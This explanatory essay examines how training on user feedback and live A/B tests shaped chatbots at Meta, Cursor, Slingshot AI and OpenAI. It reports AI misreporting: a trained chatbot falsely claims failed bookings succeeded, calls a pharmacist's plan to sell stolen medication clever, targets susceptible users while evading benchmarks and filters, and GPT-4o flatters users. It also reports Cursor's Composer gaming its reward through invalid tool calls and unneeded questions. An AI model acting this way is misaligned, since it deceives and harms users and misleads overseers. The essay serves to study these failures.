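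The harms also depended on the audience. When the simulated people had demographic profiles instead of life stories, training still improved the models' success in every task. Populism rose by an average of 19% and misrepresentation by an average of 18% relative to the original models, but election disinformation didn't change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

Comparing the trained models with untrained ones creates another difficulty, because fine-tuning a model on its own messages might change how often it makes things up, whatever the audience prefers. A control group trained on randomly chosen messages would help to separate this effect from that of the audience's preferences, much as the neutral condition did in Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market.

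### Learning which users to exploit

A chatbot can give different people different answers, unlike a sales pitch that is the same for every customer. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when training rewards a chatbot for pleasing each user.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot that had been through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated their conversations with it. In each round, the researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot to make answers like those in the first group more likely and answers like those in the second less likely, then collected new conversations.

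In one task, a user wanted to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool always failed. The user couldn't see the error and tended to give low ratings when the chatbot mentioned it. After training, the chatbot often claimed that the booking had succeeded. It sometimes tried to talk the user out of the trip instead, for example by bringing up the weather in New York.

In another task, users described problems such as smoking, gambling or theft, as if to a therapist. When every user gave high ratings for encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage all of them. One simulated user, a pharmacist, planned to fund her gambling by selling medication from work, and the chatbot told her the plan was clever.

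The researchers then tested a more realistic mix of users, in which most rewarded sound advice and a minority rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour. The chatbot could see notes about each user, which described those in the minority as gullible or dependent on it. Even when the minority was only 2% of users, the trained chatbot encouraged their harmful behaviour and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

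The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour even when the notes didn't mention gullibility. In a follow-up, half the users were susceptible, and the only visible difference between the groups was that susceptible users preferred red and the others preferred blue. The chatbot learned the behaviour faster than when the notes described character. In another version, the two groups began with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by their replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

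When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, so these tests did not reveal the problem. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the benchmark scores but had little effect on the harmful behaviour in the therapy task, even when they made up 75% of the data.

Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked somewhat better. In the booking task, however, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and learned to discourage them in subtler ways that the filter was less likely to catch.

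Williams and colleagues wrote the susceptible users' preferences into the simulation, so their results don't show how many real people would reward such answers. The conversations had only one or two exchanges. Training over as many as ten was unstable and didn't produce noticeably more harm. The experiment shows that if a small group gives this kind of feedback and the model can recognise its members, good feedback from everyone else may not protect that group.

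### Why choosing between versions is different

Suppose a flattering answer raises the chance of a thumbs-up by 40 percentage points among the 2% of users who are susceptible, and lowers it by 30 points among the other 98%. The average effects of two possible policies are

flatter everyone: 0.02 × 40 − 0.98 × 30 = −28.6 points

flatter only susceptible users: 0.02 × 40 = +0.8 points

Training on individual answers can find the second policy because the push on a behaviour, b × p × (1 − p), can differ between groups of users that the model can recognise. The effect of flattery on the score, b, is positive for susceptible users and negative for the others, so gradient descent makes flattery more common with susceptible users and less common with everyone else. Because the susceptible group is small, the model gets feedback from it less often, but that feedback still favours flattery. In a run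 the size of Meta's, 2% of users would still supply about 25,600 prompts.

The model has to be able to distinguish susceptible users from others. In this example, flattery increases the expected reward only if the user has at least a 43% chance of being susceptible. When 2% of all users are susceptible, a single clue would have to be about 37 times as common among them as among other users to reach that threshold. A note that calls someone gullible might be enough, but a slightly more trusting tone probably wouldn't be.

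*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) points out that if nothing reveals the type of user, preference learning in theory optimises an average over all types. In the example above, the average effect of flattery is negative, so training without clues to the user's type would discourage it for everyone. The paper's experiments also produced targeting like that found by Williams and colleagues. The paper contrasts this with training in which the user's goal is hidden, which it considers the usual case when developers train models for empathy.

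Choosing between whole versions also relies on an average. If a company compares a version that flatters everyone with one that flatters nobody, it will keep the second. It can select targeted flattery only if one of its candidates already has it, and staff are unlikely to build such a version on purpose. With ten types of user, there are 1,024 ways to decide which of them to flatter, so four candidates with random combinations would have only about a 0.4% chance of including the best one. Training can adjust the model's answers to all ten types at the same time.

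But live tests offer little protection once training has produced a targeted version. If about half of all rated answers get a thumbs-up, a large company could easily run a test big enough to detect the 0.8-point gain (62,500 users per arm, each rating one answer), and the targeted version would win. To notice the harm, staff would have to look at the susceptible users separately, which is difficult if they don't know what distinguishes those users.

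### Retraining within hours

Adapting to the situation can also be what users want. A coding assistant should offer a suggestion when it can predict what a programmer is about to type, and otherwise suggest nothing. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how Cursor trained its Tab model to do this. Tab predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. It handles more than 400 million requests a day.

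In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one costs 0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion is therefore worthwhile only when p is above 25%. The model doesn't have to report this probability, because training adjusts its behaviour directly. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions should then have stayed about the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), while the number of unwanted ones fell.

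Cursor needed fresh data for every update because the formula for reinforcement learning averages over answers from the model being updated, and after one update the old answers come from a slightly different model. Cursor therefore released the new model to users, collected their reactions and updated it again. Each of these steps took 1.5 to 2 hours. Jain contrasts this with most other providers, which release a new model every few months. GitHub, for example, describes several major updates to the model behind its edit suggestions since launching it.

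RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source system of the same kind. It records an acceptance if the user presses Tab, and a rejection if the user makes a different edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. This method needs no reward model, but it records a rejection when a programmer spends more than 10 seconds reading a good suggestion.

In March 2026, Cursor described a similar method for Composer, its model for longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company could release an improved version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor turned billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, updated all the model's weights and ran automatic tests before releasing the result.

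At that pace, a company could release between 300 and 440 versions in the two to three months between GPT-4o's major updates. That pace is still much slower than ordinary training. The Meta run completed a step every 9 to 17 seconds, so each of Tab's steps took several hundred times as long. Jackson and colleagues also found that the signal was noisy enough to require large batches, which a product with few users could not supply.

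In an A/B test, the training increased the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code by 2.28%. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response time by 10.3%. Whether code survives is arguably a better signal than a heart, since programmers often run their code and discover mistakes. But an edit with an unnoticed security flaw can survive for months.

Faster retraining didn't prevent reward hacking. Composer often has to call tools, for example to read a file, and Cursor at first discarded any training example with an invalid call. Because invalid calls never received a negative reward, Composer began to make them on tasks where it was likely to fail. Presumably, training made failed attempts less likely, and since the probabilities of all possible outputs must add up to one, the unpunished invalid calls became more likely. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls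 as failures.

A second problem was that Composer could avoid a penalty for bad code by asking a clarifying question instead of writing any, because part of the reward depended on the edits it made. The share of responses with edits began to fall sharply. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk with live users but also more likely to be caught, because people trying to finish real work will notice it. They say each attempt then becomes something like a bug report. This argument is convincing for a programming assistant that keeps asking unnecessary questions, but much less so for the therapy simulation, where susceptible users gave high ratings to the answers that harmed them.

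Cursor was also exploring ways to adapt Composer to particular organisations, whose code may differ from that of other users. Training on an organisation's reactions can do this without anyone describing the differences, just as training on users' reactions taught the simulated therapist that those who liked red would reward bad advice.

Longer tasks may slow this kind of training again. Composer usually received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background for hours before anyone looks at the result. They think the feedback will be less frequent but clearer, because the user will judge a finished piece of work. It will also cover many more of the agent's decisions at once, so it will be harder to tell which decisions to reinforce.

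## Live tests that choose between versions

Meta and Slingshot AI have both described how they improved a chatbot through repeated live tests. Meta retrained its social chatbot about once a month and checked each version in a week-long A/B test. Most versions increased use, but the version that scored highest against its predecessor on Meta's reward model did not. Slingshot AI changed only the system prompt of its mental health chatbot and estimates that next-day retention rose by about 13%. Neither company tested whether the changes were good for users in the long run.

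### One cycle at Meta

*CharacterFlywheel* covers 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta tested the first seven mostly in-house, opened the product to the public on 29 July 2024 and had released eight more by March 2025.

Meta wanted people to use the chatbot on more days and to use it more. Its researchers call these goals non-differentiable, because no formula connects the model's parameters to whether someone opens Instagram tomorrow, so there is no gradient to follow. They trained reward models as stand-ins, optimised the chatbot for those, and then went back to live users to check the result. One cycle worked roughly like this:

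1. Meta logged conversations with the current version and removed private or unsafe material and near-duplicates. No single character could supply more than 3% of the sample.
2. Annotators compared answers, picked the more engaging one and rewrote bad ones.
3. Meta trained reward models on the annotators' choices, and smaller models to predict users' reactions.
4. It fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on high-scoring answers, made small corrections for safety and style, and finished with reinforcement learning.
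5. Automatic tests compared the new version with the old one. One of them was the win rate, which is how often the reward model gives the new version's answer the higher score.
6. A seven-day A/B test compared the two versions on live users, usually with 10% of traffic in each arm.

Each version apparently started again from the original Llama model. If so, it inherited its predecessor's data but not its parameters.

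The eight public versions came out between 19 August 2024 and 25 March 2025, an average of about 31 days apart. The gaps grew from about three weeks to about six.

Meta's reward models went out of date quickly, so it needed fresh data and could not have trained against one fixed score for half a year. A reward model trained on annotations up to 23 September 2024 agreed with the annotators on 72.5% of that month's comparisons of logged conversations, but on only 57.2% of the next month's. When the annotators themselves chatted with the characters, it agreed with them on 50.3% of the next month's comparisons, which is about chance.

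### What the live tests measured

Meta reports two measures, breadth and depth. Breadth is the share of days in the test week on which a user was active, averaged over everyone in the arm. Depth is the average amount of use among people who used the chatbot at all. The table gives the changes in both with their 95% margins of error, along with the win rates on prompts from real users and from Meta's internal testers.

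| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user prompts | Win rate, internal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% ± 1.3 | +3.5% ± 4.4 | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% ± 1.0 | +1.4% ± 4.5 | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% ± 1.2 | +3.8% ± 3.5 | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% ± 1.0 | +18.2% ± 2.5 | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% ± 0.4 | −2.9% ± 2.7 | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% ± 0.6 | +19.4% ± 2.3 | 58.8% | 57.3% |
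| 14 | +8.8% ± 2.4 | +11.2% ± 3.9 | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% ± 0.5 | +5.0% ± 1.0 | 55.7% | 50.3% |

The figures show that six of the eight versions increased both breadth and depth, while version 8 lost a little breadth and version 12 lost depth. Meta says that seven versions increased both, but seven is the number that increased each measure separately. Four versions (10, 11, 13 and 14) had clear gains in both. The largest gains, 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth, came from different versions and are probably somewhat overestimated because of the winner's curse.

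Some of the gains came mostly from pictures rather than better conversation. Version 9 could draw pictures on request, which raised breadth by 1.7% in a test against a text-only version, about as much as version 9 gained in total. In version 10 the characters also sent pictures unprompted, and Meta calls this the main reason for that version's gain.

Depth is also an imperfect measure, because a version can raise it by driving away light users. Suppose 50 people send ten messages a week and another 50 send two, for an average of six. If 25 of the light users leave, the average rises to 7.3, even though the total falls from 600 messages to 550. This is unlikely to explain the rise in depth for versions 11, 13 and 14, because breadth rose too.

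All the figures are relative, so an 8.8% increase in breadth could mean a rise from 10% of days to 10.9%, or from 50% to 54.4%. The researchers all did the work at Meta, and outsiders can't check it without the underlying data. A week is also short, so some of the extra use may have been curiosity about something new.

### Version 12

Version 12 had the highest win rate on user prompts, at 70.7%. In the live test, breadth stayed the same and depth fell by 2.9%.

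Meta's explanation is that training had over-optimised the reward model's score. The chatbot had moved toward kinds of answer that the reward model couldn't judge well, so its score kept rising after the answers had stopped improving. The win rate of only 43.7% on internal prompts was a warning before the live test, but the researchers had no established rule for which of the two conflicting scores to believe. The live test gave them a measurement that training had not optimised directly. Version 12 is on the list of released versions, so the test may not have kept it from users, but it did change how Meta trained the next versions.

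The researchers decided that the win rate should stay below 65%, and ideally near 60%. The evidence for this particular limit is weak. Version 11 exceeded it and did very well. *CharacterFlywheel* states that versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit, but version 14 had a win rate of 68.1% on user prompts and also had the largest gain in breadth. The gap between the two win rates is a better warning sign. It was 27 points for version 12, 11 points for version 14, and less than six for all the others.

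The correlation between the win rate on user prompts and the change in breadth is about 0.85 without version 12 and 0.50 with it. There are very few data points, and leaving out the exception makes any pattern look better. Still, the reward model seems to have been a useful guide until training pushed its score furthest.

### When users change what they ask

A win rate compares two versions on the same prompts. In a live test, people choose their own prompts, and their later prompts depend on the answers they have received. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) shows that this can reverse the ranking of two models.

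In Li's example, people ask for help with a routine email. An old model and a new one both produce a usable draft 90% of the time, but the new model's draft is excellent 80% of the time and the old model's only 10%. People who get an excellent draft then try a difficult email, people who get an ordinary one ask for another routine email, and the rest give up. On difficult emails the new model succeeds 70% of the time and the old one 30%. The success rates for the second request are

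new model: 1/9 × 90% + 8/9 × 70% = 72.2%

old model: 8/9 × 90% + 1/9 × 30% = 83.3%

The new model is at least as good at both kinds of email, but a live test of success rates would favour the old one, because users trusted the new model with harder work.

Conversely, a model can raise its success rate by steering people toward easy requests, the kind of strategy Krueger and colleagues worried about. A test may also miss a real improvement if people have learned from the old version not to ask for certain things. Experimenters often discard the first few days of a test to remove the effect of novelty, but Li points out that this gives more weight to the later days, when the two groups' requests may differ most.

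This is another possible explanation for version 12, whose users may have moved on to different kinds of conversation. But over-optimisation better explains its low win rate on internal prompts, because that comparison used the same prompts for both versions. Meta's live tests also measured use rather than success, so harder requests didn't automatically count against a version. However, a person who asks three times because the first two answers were useless may look more engaged than one who got a good answer at once.

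### Why users' reactions made poor rewards

Meta could also have rewarded the chatbot directly for predicted user reactions, such as a thumbs-up or a reply within ten minutes. Its researchers found four biases that made this unsafe.

Users often don't give a thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question, but do give one to the concrete answer that follows, so a model trained on these ratings favours long answers over questions. Users also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, during the thanks and good nights. Han and colleagues' model developed its tendency to say goodbye in a similar way.

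The other two concern the conversation as a whole. The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model can make good predictions just by recognising the kind of conversation. It also relies too much on how satisfied the user already seemed. In principle, these errors should mostly cancel out when training compares several answers to the same message, since they all get the same bonus. But the errors won't cancel out if an answer can change the kind of conversation, for example by making a friendly chat romantic.

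Meta therefore used predicted reactions only to help rank answers for fine-tuning, which limits how far these biases can move the model.

### Tone, refusals and emoji

The chatbot became more cheerful, as the share of its answers with positive sentiment rose from 47.3% in version 1 to 55.6% in version 7 and 63.0% in version 8. More than half of this rise came before the public launch, so training on annotators' choices is a more likely cause than customers' behaviour. This fits the prediction that training can change a chatbot's tone before the market has time to respond. Meta gives no sentiment figures after version 8, so it isn't clear whether the versions with the largest gains in use were also the most cheerful.

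The chatbot also refused fewer harmless requests. On internal prompts, the rate of false refusals rose from 19.6% to 29.0% in version 5, then fell to 14.6% by version 15. On user prompts, it fell from 48.8% in version 9 to 14.9% in version 14, then rose to 20.4%. The main text of *CharacterFlywheel* reports a fall on user prompts from over 20% to under 5%, which doesn't match the figures in its appendix.

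The main text's account of emoji use doesn't match the appendix either. According to the main text, emoji use jumped in versions 11 and 12, and Meta then brought it down by changing the annotators' guidelines and the training data. In the appendix, 15.9% of version 11's answers and 16.7% of version 12's contain an emoji, less than for version 10 (20.2%) or version 1 (27.8%).

In a separate experiment, the researchers removed all emoji from the text that the reward model saw, so emoji could not affect the score. Over 120 steps of reinforcement learning, the average number of emoji still rose from 0.2 to 0.48. The researchers think the chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in the training conversations. A trait can therefore spread during training even when it doesn't affect the score, and developers may have to remove it from the training conversations as well as from the scoring.

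Abilities that users don't need can also decline without affecting the live results. People who chat with fictional characters, for example, would hardly notice a change in the chatbot's programming ability. Between versions 8 and 14, its accuracy on one set of short programming problems fell from 70.0% to 55.8%. Its accuracy on another set was 76.2% in both versions, so the decline didn't extend to all programming problems.

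### Testing the training method

Meta also used live tests to compare training methods. It trained two models from the same starting point and the same data, one with online DPO (direct preference optimisation) and one with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). In online DPO, the model writes answers, and training makes the better of a pair more likely and the worse less likely. GRPO scores a group of answers and compares each with the group's average.

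The GRPO version had 1.52% more breadth, a little below the median gain of 1.9% for the eight public versions, and Meta switched to GRPO. The researchers think it worked better because it uses the score of every answer. Users didn't know or care which formula Meta was using, but their behaviour determined which one it used to update its later models. The live test supplied one bit of information that affected every later training step.

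In another test, Meta compared two sets of prompts for reinforcement learning. Training on recent users' prompts gave 1.6% more breadth and 10.6% more depth than training on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. Meta doesn't give margins of error for either comparison, so the smaller differences in breadth could be partly due to chance.

### Selection without training

Slingshot AI's mental health chatbot, Ash, is a simpler case because the company changed only the system prompt. It had already trained the model on more than 900,000 hours of transcripts (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*). *SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) describes eight rounds in which the company revised the prompt and kept the revisions that brought more people back the next day.

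In each round, a group of AI agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 searches thousands of logged conversations for recurring faults, runs code to count them and writes revised prompts. Clinicians review these candidates, and one to three go into a live test against the current prompt for about 48 hours. Slingshot AI first rules out any candidate that does worse on checks for safety violations and sycophancy. It then adopts the remaining candidate with the largest gain in next-day retention, or keeps the current prompt if none improved retention.

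The agents' work takes about an hour and costs $66 on average, so the live test accounts for most of the time. But the test contributes little information. Slingshot AI tried 19 candidates over the eight rounds, and choosing among them and the existing prompts provides at most about 14 bits. Most of the information in the final prompt must have come from the agents' analysis of the conversations and from what Claude already knew about giving support.

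The promoted prompts tell Ash to let the user decide how deep the conversation goes. If someone complains that their dog keeps peeing on the floor, Ash should talk about the dog and not suggest that the real problem is a feeling of losing control. It should also give practical advice when asked, and drop a subject when the user wants to.

### How much retention improved

Zhu and colleagues report both the measured gains and a set of lower estimates that correct for the winner's curse:

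| Round | Change to the prompt | Measured gain | Adjusted gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First prompt from the agents | +5.91% | +1.63% |
| 2 | Slower pace in the first session | +2.45% | +1.48% |
| 3 | None, old prompt kept | – | – |
| 4 | Slower pace, no jargon | +1.52% | +1.10% |
| 5 | Honest rather than agreeable | +5.12% | +2.56% |
| 6 | Distinctive writing voice | +1.77% | +1.30% |
| 7 | More varied responses | +3.09% | +1.91% |
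| 8 | Active identity construction | +6.53% | +2.53% |
| All | | +29.4% | +13.2% |

Only rounds 5 and 8 were convincing on their own. The adjustment moves each measured gain toward the average for all 19 candidates, which was 1.02%:

adjusted gain = average gain + b × (measured gain − average gain)

The term b is the share of the variance that comes from real differences between prompts rather than measurement error. In round 1, the standard deviation was 5 points for the error and about 1.9 points for the real differences, so b is only 0.12. The measured gain of 5.91% therefore shrinks to 1.63%.

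The 95% interval for the total runs from 4.4% to 22.7%, but it was calculated as if the average of 1.02% were known exactly. Each candidate's estimate has an error of about three points, so the average of the 19 candidates is uncertain by roughly 0.8 points. If the average candidate had been no better than the old prompt, the same method would put the total at about 8%. Retention probably did rise, but the 13% estimate is less certain than the interval suggests.

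Comparing against users who stayed on the original prompt would have been a more direct test, but Slingshot AI had no such group because its policy is not to keep people on a prompt it believes is worse. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026) notes that companies often can't keep a control group on an old model. Retention across the whole product rose by 13.7% over the same period, but the app was changing in other ways too, and Zhu and colleagues don't treat the rise as confirmation.

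### Flattery and overfitting

In the fourth round, one candidate prompt told Ash to be briefer. The automatic check flagged 13.78% of its messages as sycophantic, compared with 2.72% for the existing prompt. Nobody had asked for sycophancy, so it was a correlated trait, and Slingshot AI barred the candidate from promotion. Zhu and colleagues call the candidate's retention "acceptable" and describe the promoted prompt as the one with the largest gain, so the check may not have changed which candidate won. But without the check, nothing in the procedure would have prevented a sycophantic prompt from winning another round.

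Selecting for retention didn't always favour flattery. The prompt that told Ash to be honest rather than agreeable had one of the two clearest gains, and the sycophancy rate of the promoted prompts stayed between about 1.6% and 2.7%. But clinicians and automatic checks had screened the candidates, so these results don't show which kinds of prompts would be selected without screening.

Selection among prompts can also overfit, as training did in Meta's version 12. Zhu and colleagues also compared their agents with simpler ways of revising a prompt on three standard benchmarks. For labelling financial terms, the agents kept adding rules until the prompt was about 12,000 tokens long. That prompt had the highest accuracy on the examples used to develop it, but a simpler search did slightly better on new ones (77.5% against 76.5%). The agents were one point ahead on financial formulas and slightly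 behind on tasks that used several apps. Zhu and colleagues think the agents' careful analysis is more valuable in open-ended conversation, but they didn't run a simpler method on Ash for comparison.

### Use and welfare

Slingshot AI selects for retention because it is easy to record, while measuring changes in symptoms takes longer and requires surveys. Zhu and colleagues argue that retention is an adequate proxy because people who use Ash more also tend to improve more.

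The link between how much people use Ash, a conversational AI, and how well they do is weak. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,284 new users who filled in questionnaires at the start and after four weeks. On average, their life satisfaction rose from 4.96 to 5.46 out of 10, and their sleep and relationships also improved. People who used Ash on more days did slightly better, but the number of active days explained only about 1% of the variation in life satisfaction at four weeks, after adjusting for the starting level. The number of messages predicted none of the measures of daily functioning.

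Each additional active day was associated with 0.027 more points of life satisfaction. These users were active on about 18 of the 28 days. Even if use caused the higher satisfaction, and a 13% gain in next-day retention meant 13% more active days, life satisfaction would rise by only about 0.06 points.

The study had no comparison group, so some people might have improved anyway, and it left out everyone who stopped answering. Three of its four authors are affiliated with Slingshot AI. Hull and colleagues also had no comparison group when they followed 299 people with depression or anxiety. They classed 57.2% as non-responders and found that, among the rest, more use was associated with larger improvements. Using Ash may have helped these people, or they may have kept using it because they were improving. Good help can even lower next-day retention, since someone who solves a problem in one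 conversation may have no reason to return.

The gap between use and welfare may be wider for Meta's characters, which many people use for entertainment. Meta ran safety tests before each release but reported only breadth and depth from its live tests. Common Sense Media (2025), an organisation that reviews technology for families, assessed Meta's chatbots and recommended that nobody under 18 use them. It found that they took part in discussions of self-harm, ignored requests for support and claimed to be real people. The assessment doesn't show whether any particular version made these problems better or worse, and neither do breadth and depth, because a conversation about self-harm counts as use like any other.

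## Case report: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI ran into the same gap between what brings users back and what is good for them. It updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users too heavily. Training had made the model more flattering, and version testing had favored it over the alternatives. OpenAI later removed GPT-4o itself from ChatGPT, restored it when users protested, and removed it again in February 2026.

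### Two accounts of the release

OpenAI published a short statement on 29 April 2025 and a longer account on 2 May. In November, the *New York Times* published *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), an investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI had the data but also a reputation to protect. The reporters had less at stake, though some of their most important details come from a few unnamed employees.

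Both accounts say that staff test many small changes to the training recipe separately, then combine them into candidate models. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers built many candidates for the April update and kept a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. OpenAI tried these on some of its users, and a version known internally as HH stood out.

The accounts differ on several points:

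| | OpenAI | Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
|---|---|---|
| Result of the live test | The users who tried the update seemed to like it | Users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back daily (four employees) |
| Expert testers | Some said the model felt slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy | The team responsible for tone found HH too eager to validate users and set up a chat channel about sycophancy (three employees) |
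| Cause | Several changes may have combined | Training gave too much weight to exchanges that users liked |
| Version restored | An earlier one with more balanced answers | GG, released in late March, which was also sycophantic |

The disagreement about the testers matters most because, if they named sycophancy, OpenAI overruled a specific warning rather than a vague unease. The two accounts may be compatible, since OpenAI acknowledges that staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and comments in a chat channel are not formal test results. In either case, OpenAI released the update because the numbers looked good.

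OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the flattery, and on Monday it started to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

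### What training contributed

OpenAI combines several weighted reward signals during reinforcement learning. It believes that its main signal had been limiting sycophancy, and that the April changes together weakened that signal's influence. These changes included the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, adjustments to memory, and fresher training data.

An invented example shows how changes that look harmless separately can do this together. Suppose the main signal lowers a flattering answer's score by 0.3 points, and each of two changes raises it by 0.2. With either change alone, flattery still lowers the score by 0.1 points, so training discourages it and testing that change reveals no problem. With both changes, flattery raises the score by 0.1 points, and thousands of training steps make it more common.

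To isolate the cause, OpenAI would have had to train more models with some of the changes left out. It reported no such experiment in its statements, and it called its explanation an early assessment. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that teams examined HH's ingredients and identified the weight on exchanges that users liked as the cause. This is the most plausible single cause, given how Williams and colleagues' simulated therapist responded to similar training, but it is still an inference.

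Some of the flattery may have come from the chatbot's stored memories of each user, which can affect its responses without any change to the model's parameters. OpenAI had seen cases in which these memories made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

The March version is also evidence against a single cause. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) quotes a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that the last couple of updates had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". The thumbs reward was new in April, so it can't explain the flattery in GG. However, OpenAI says it regularly uses user ratings to teach its models, and earlier versions may have learned from them in some other way.

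### What version testing contributed

OpenAI used the live test to choose among a handful of finished models, so the test didn't create the flattery. How much the choice mattered depends on how the losing candidates were trained. If they all had the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, any winner might have been sycophantic. If only HH, the winner, had it, the test was decisive. Hill and Valentino-DeVries say only that the candidates' training recipes differed slightly.

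The result also doesn't show that people preferred HH because it flattered them, since the candidates differed in science, coding and other abilities too. Outside evidence makes flattery a plausible reason. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* describes a Stanford study, published in *Science*, of 11 models that sided with people in personal dilemmas 49% more often than other humans did. The 2,400 participants preferred the flattering answers and became more convinced that they were right. But preferring a flattering answer in a study doesn't show that someone would open the app again the next day.

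The rollback is a clearer example of a correlated trait. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI went back to GG rather than an earlier version because GG had gains in mathematics, science and coding that the company didn't want to lose. OpenAI could only restore a version that already existed, so it kept some of the flattery along with those gains.

Customers had little time to switch products. OpenAI withdrew HH after three days of complaints and internal monitoring, and neither account mentions a loss of customers. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) uses the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit, when dissatisfied customers leave, and voice, when they complain. In these terms, voice led OpenAI to withdraw HH.

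Complaints may also explain how users could like HH in the test but hate it after its release. Suppose one user in 1,000 dislikes a version enough to post about it. A test on 100,000 people would include only 100 such users, too few to noticeably change the average rating. ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users would include 500,000 of them.

### Why the reward and the test shared a blind spot

The training reward came from users' ratings, and the live test also relied on users' reactions. Both can be written roughly as

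measured gain = real improvement + liking for flattery + random error

Suppose an update makes answers one point worse, but the extra flattery adds three points of approval. Apart from random error, the reward and the live test will both show a gain of two points. The two results will appear to confirm each other, and a larger test will make the company more certain that the answers improved when they actually got worse.

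The two measurements differed, since one tracked whether people returned the next day and the other whether they pressed thumbs-up. Comparing them can expose reward hacking that people find tiresome, such as the endless goodbyes that Meta's model learned from heart reactions, or a score that has stopped tracking use, as with Meta's version 12. It does not protect against a fault that makes people both press thumbs-up and come back.

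An independent check needs a standard of good behaviour that doesn't depend on whether the user is pleased. For example, testers could give the model a hopeless business plan and check whether it points out the problems. OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, but the company's release procedure included no such test for it. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

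OpenAI's safety tests that could stop a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. The company also tested for false claims and deception, but used those tests mainly to track progress. It had not yet made its research on emotional reliance part of the procedure. The remaining check was the expert testers, whose judgement didn't depend on users' approval. They noticed that something was wrong, but OpenAI had no fixed rule for weighing their impressions against a favourable A/B test.

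OpenAI also had reason to distrust how often users returned each day as a measure of benefit. With researchers at MIT, it had analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used the chatbot daily for a month. On average, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more.

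The study appeared online in March 2025, a month before HH. Its researchers suggested reminding people to take a break during very long sessions, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some employees thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. OpenAI didn't adopt the idea until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users.

The investigation found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The reporters don't compare rates between versions, so these cases can't show how much harm HH or GG caused. They do show why a rollback that depended on complaints was a poor safeguard. Someone who believed the chatbot's praise had no reason to complain, unlike the people who laughed at the soggy cereal cafe and could see the flattery.

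### Removal, return and retirement

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default on 7 August 2025. It was less flattering and pushed back more against delusions, and many users found it cold. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that some complained it had forgotten their rapport and couldn't follow the private language they had developed with GPT-4o.

OpenAI had removed GPT-4o at the launch, but within days Altman restored it for paying customers. He said OpenAI would decide when to retire it by watching how many people used it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). Wu notes that by late September ChatGPT could move a sensitive or emotional conversation to another model, whichever model the user had chosen, including GPT-4o.

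In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users and that competitive pressure had never been greater. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that he linked to a memo with a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The same month, Altman promised a version of ChatGPT that could behave more like GPT-4o for people who wanted it.

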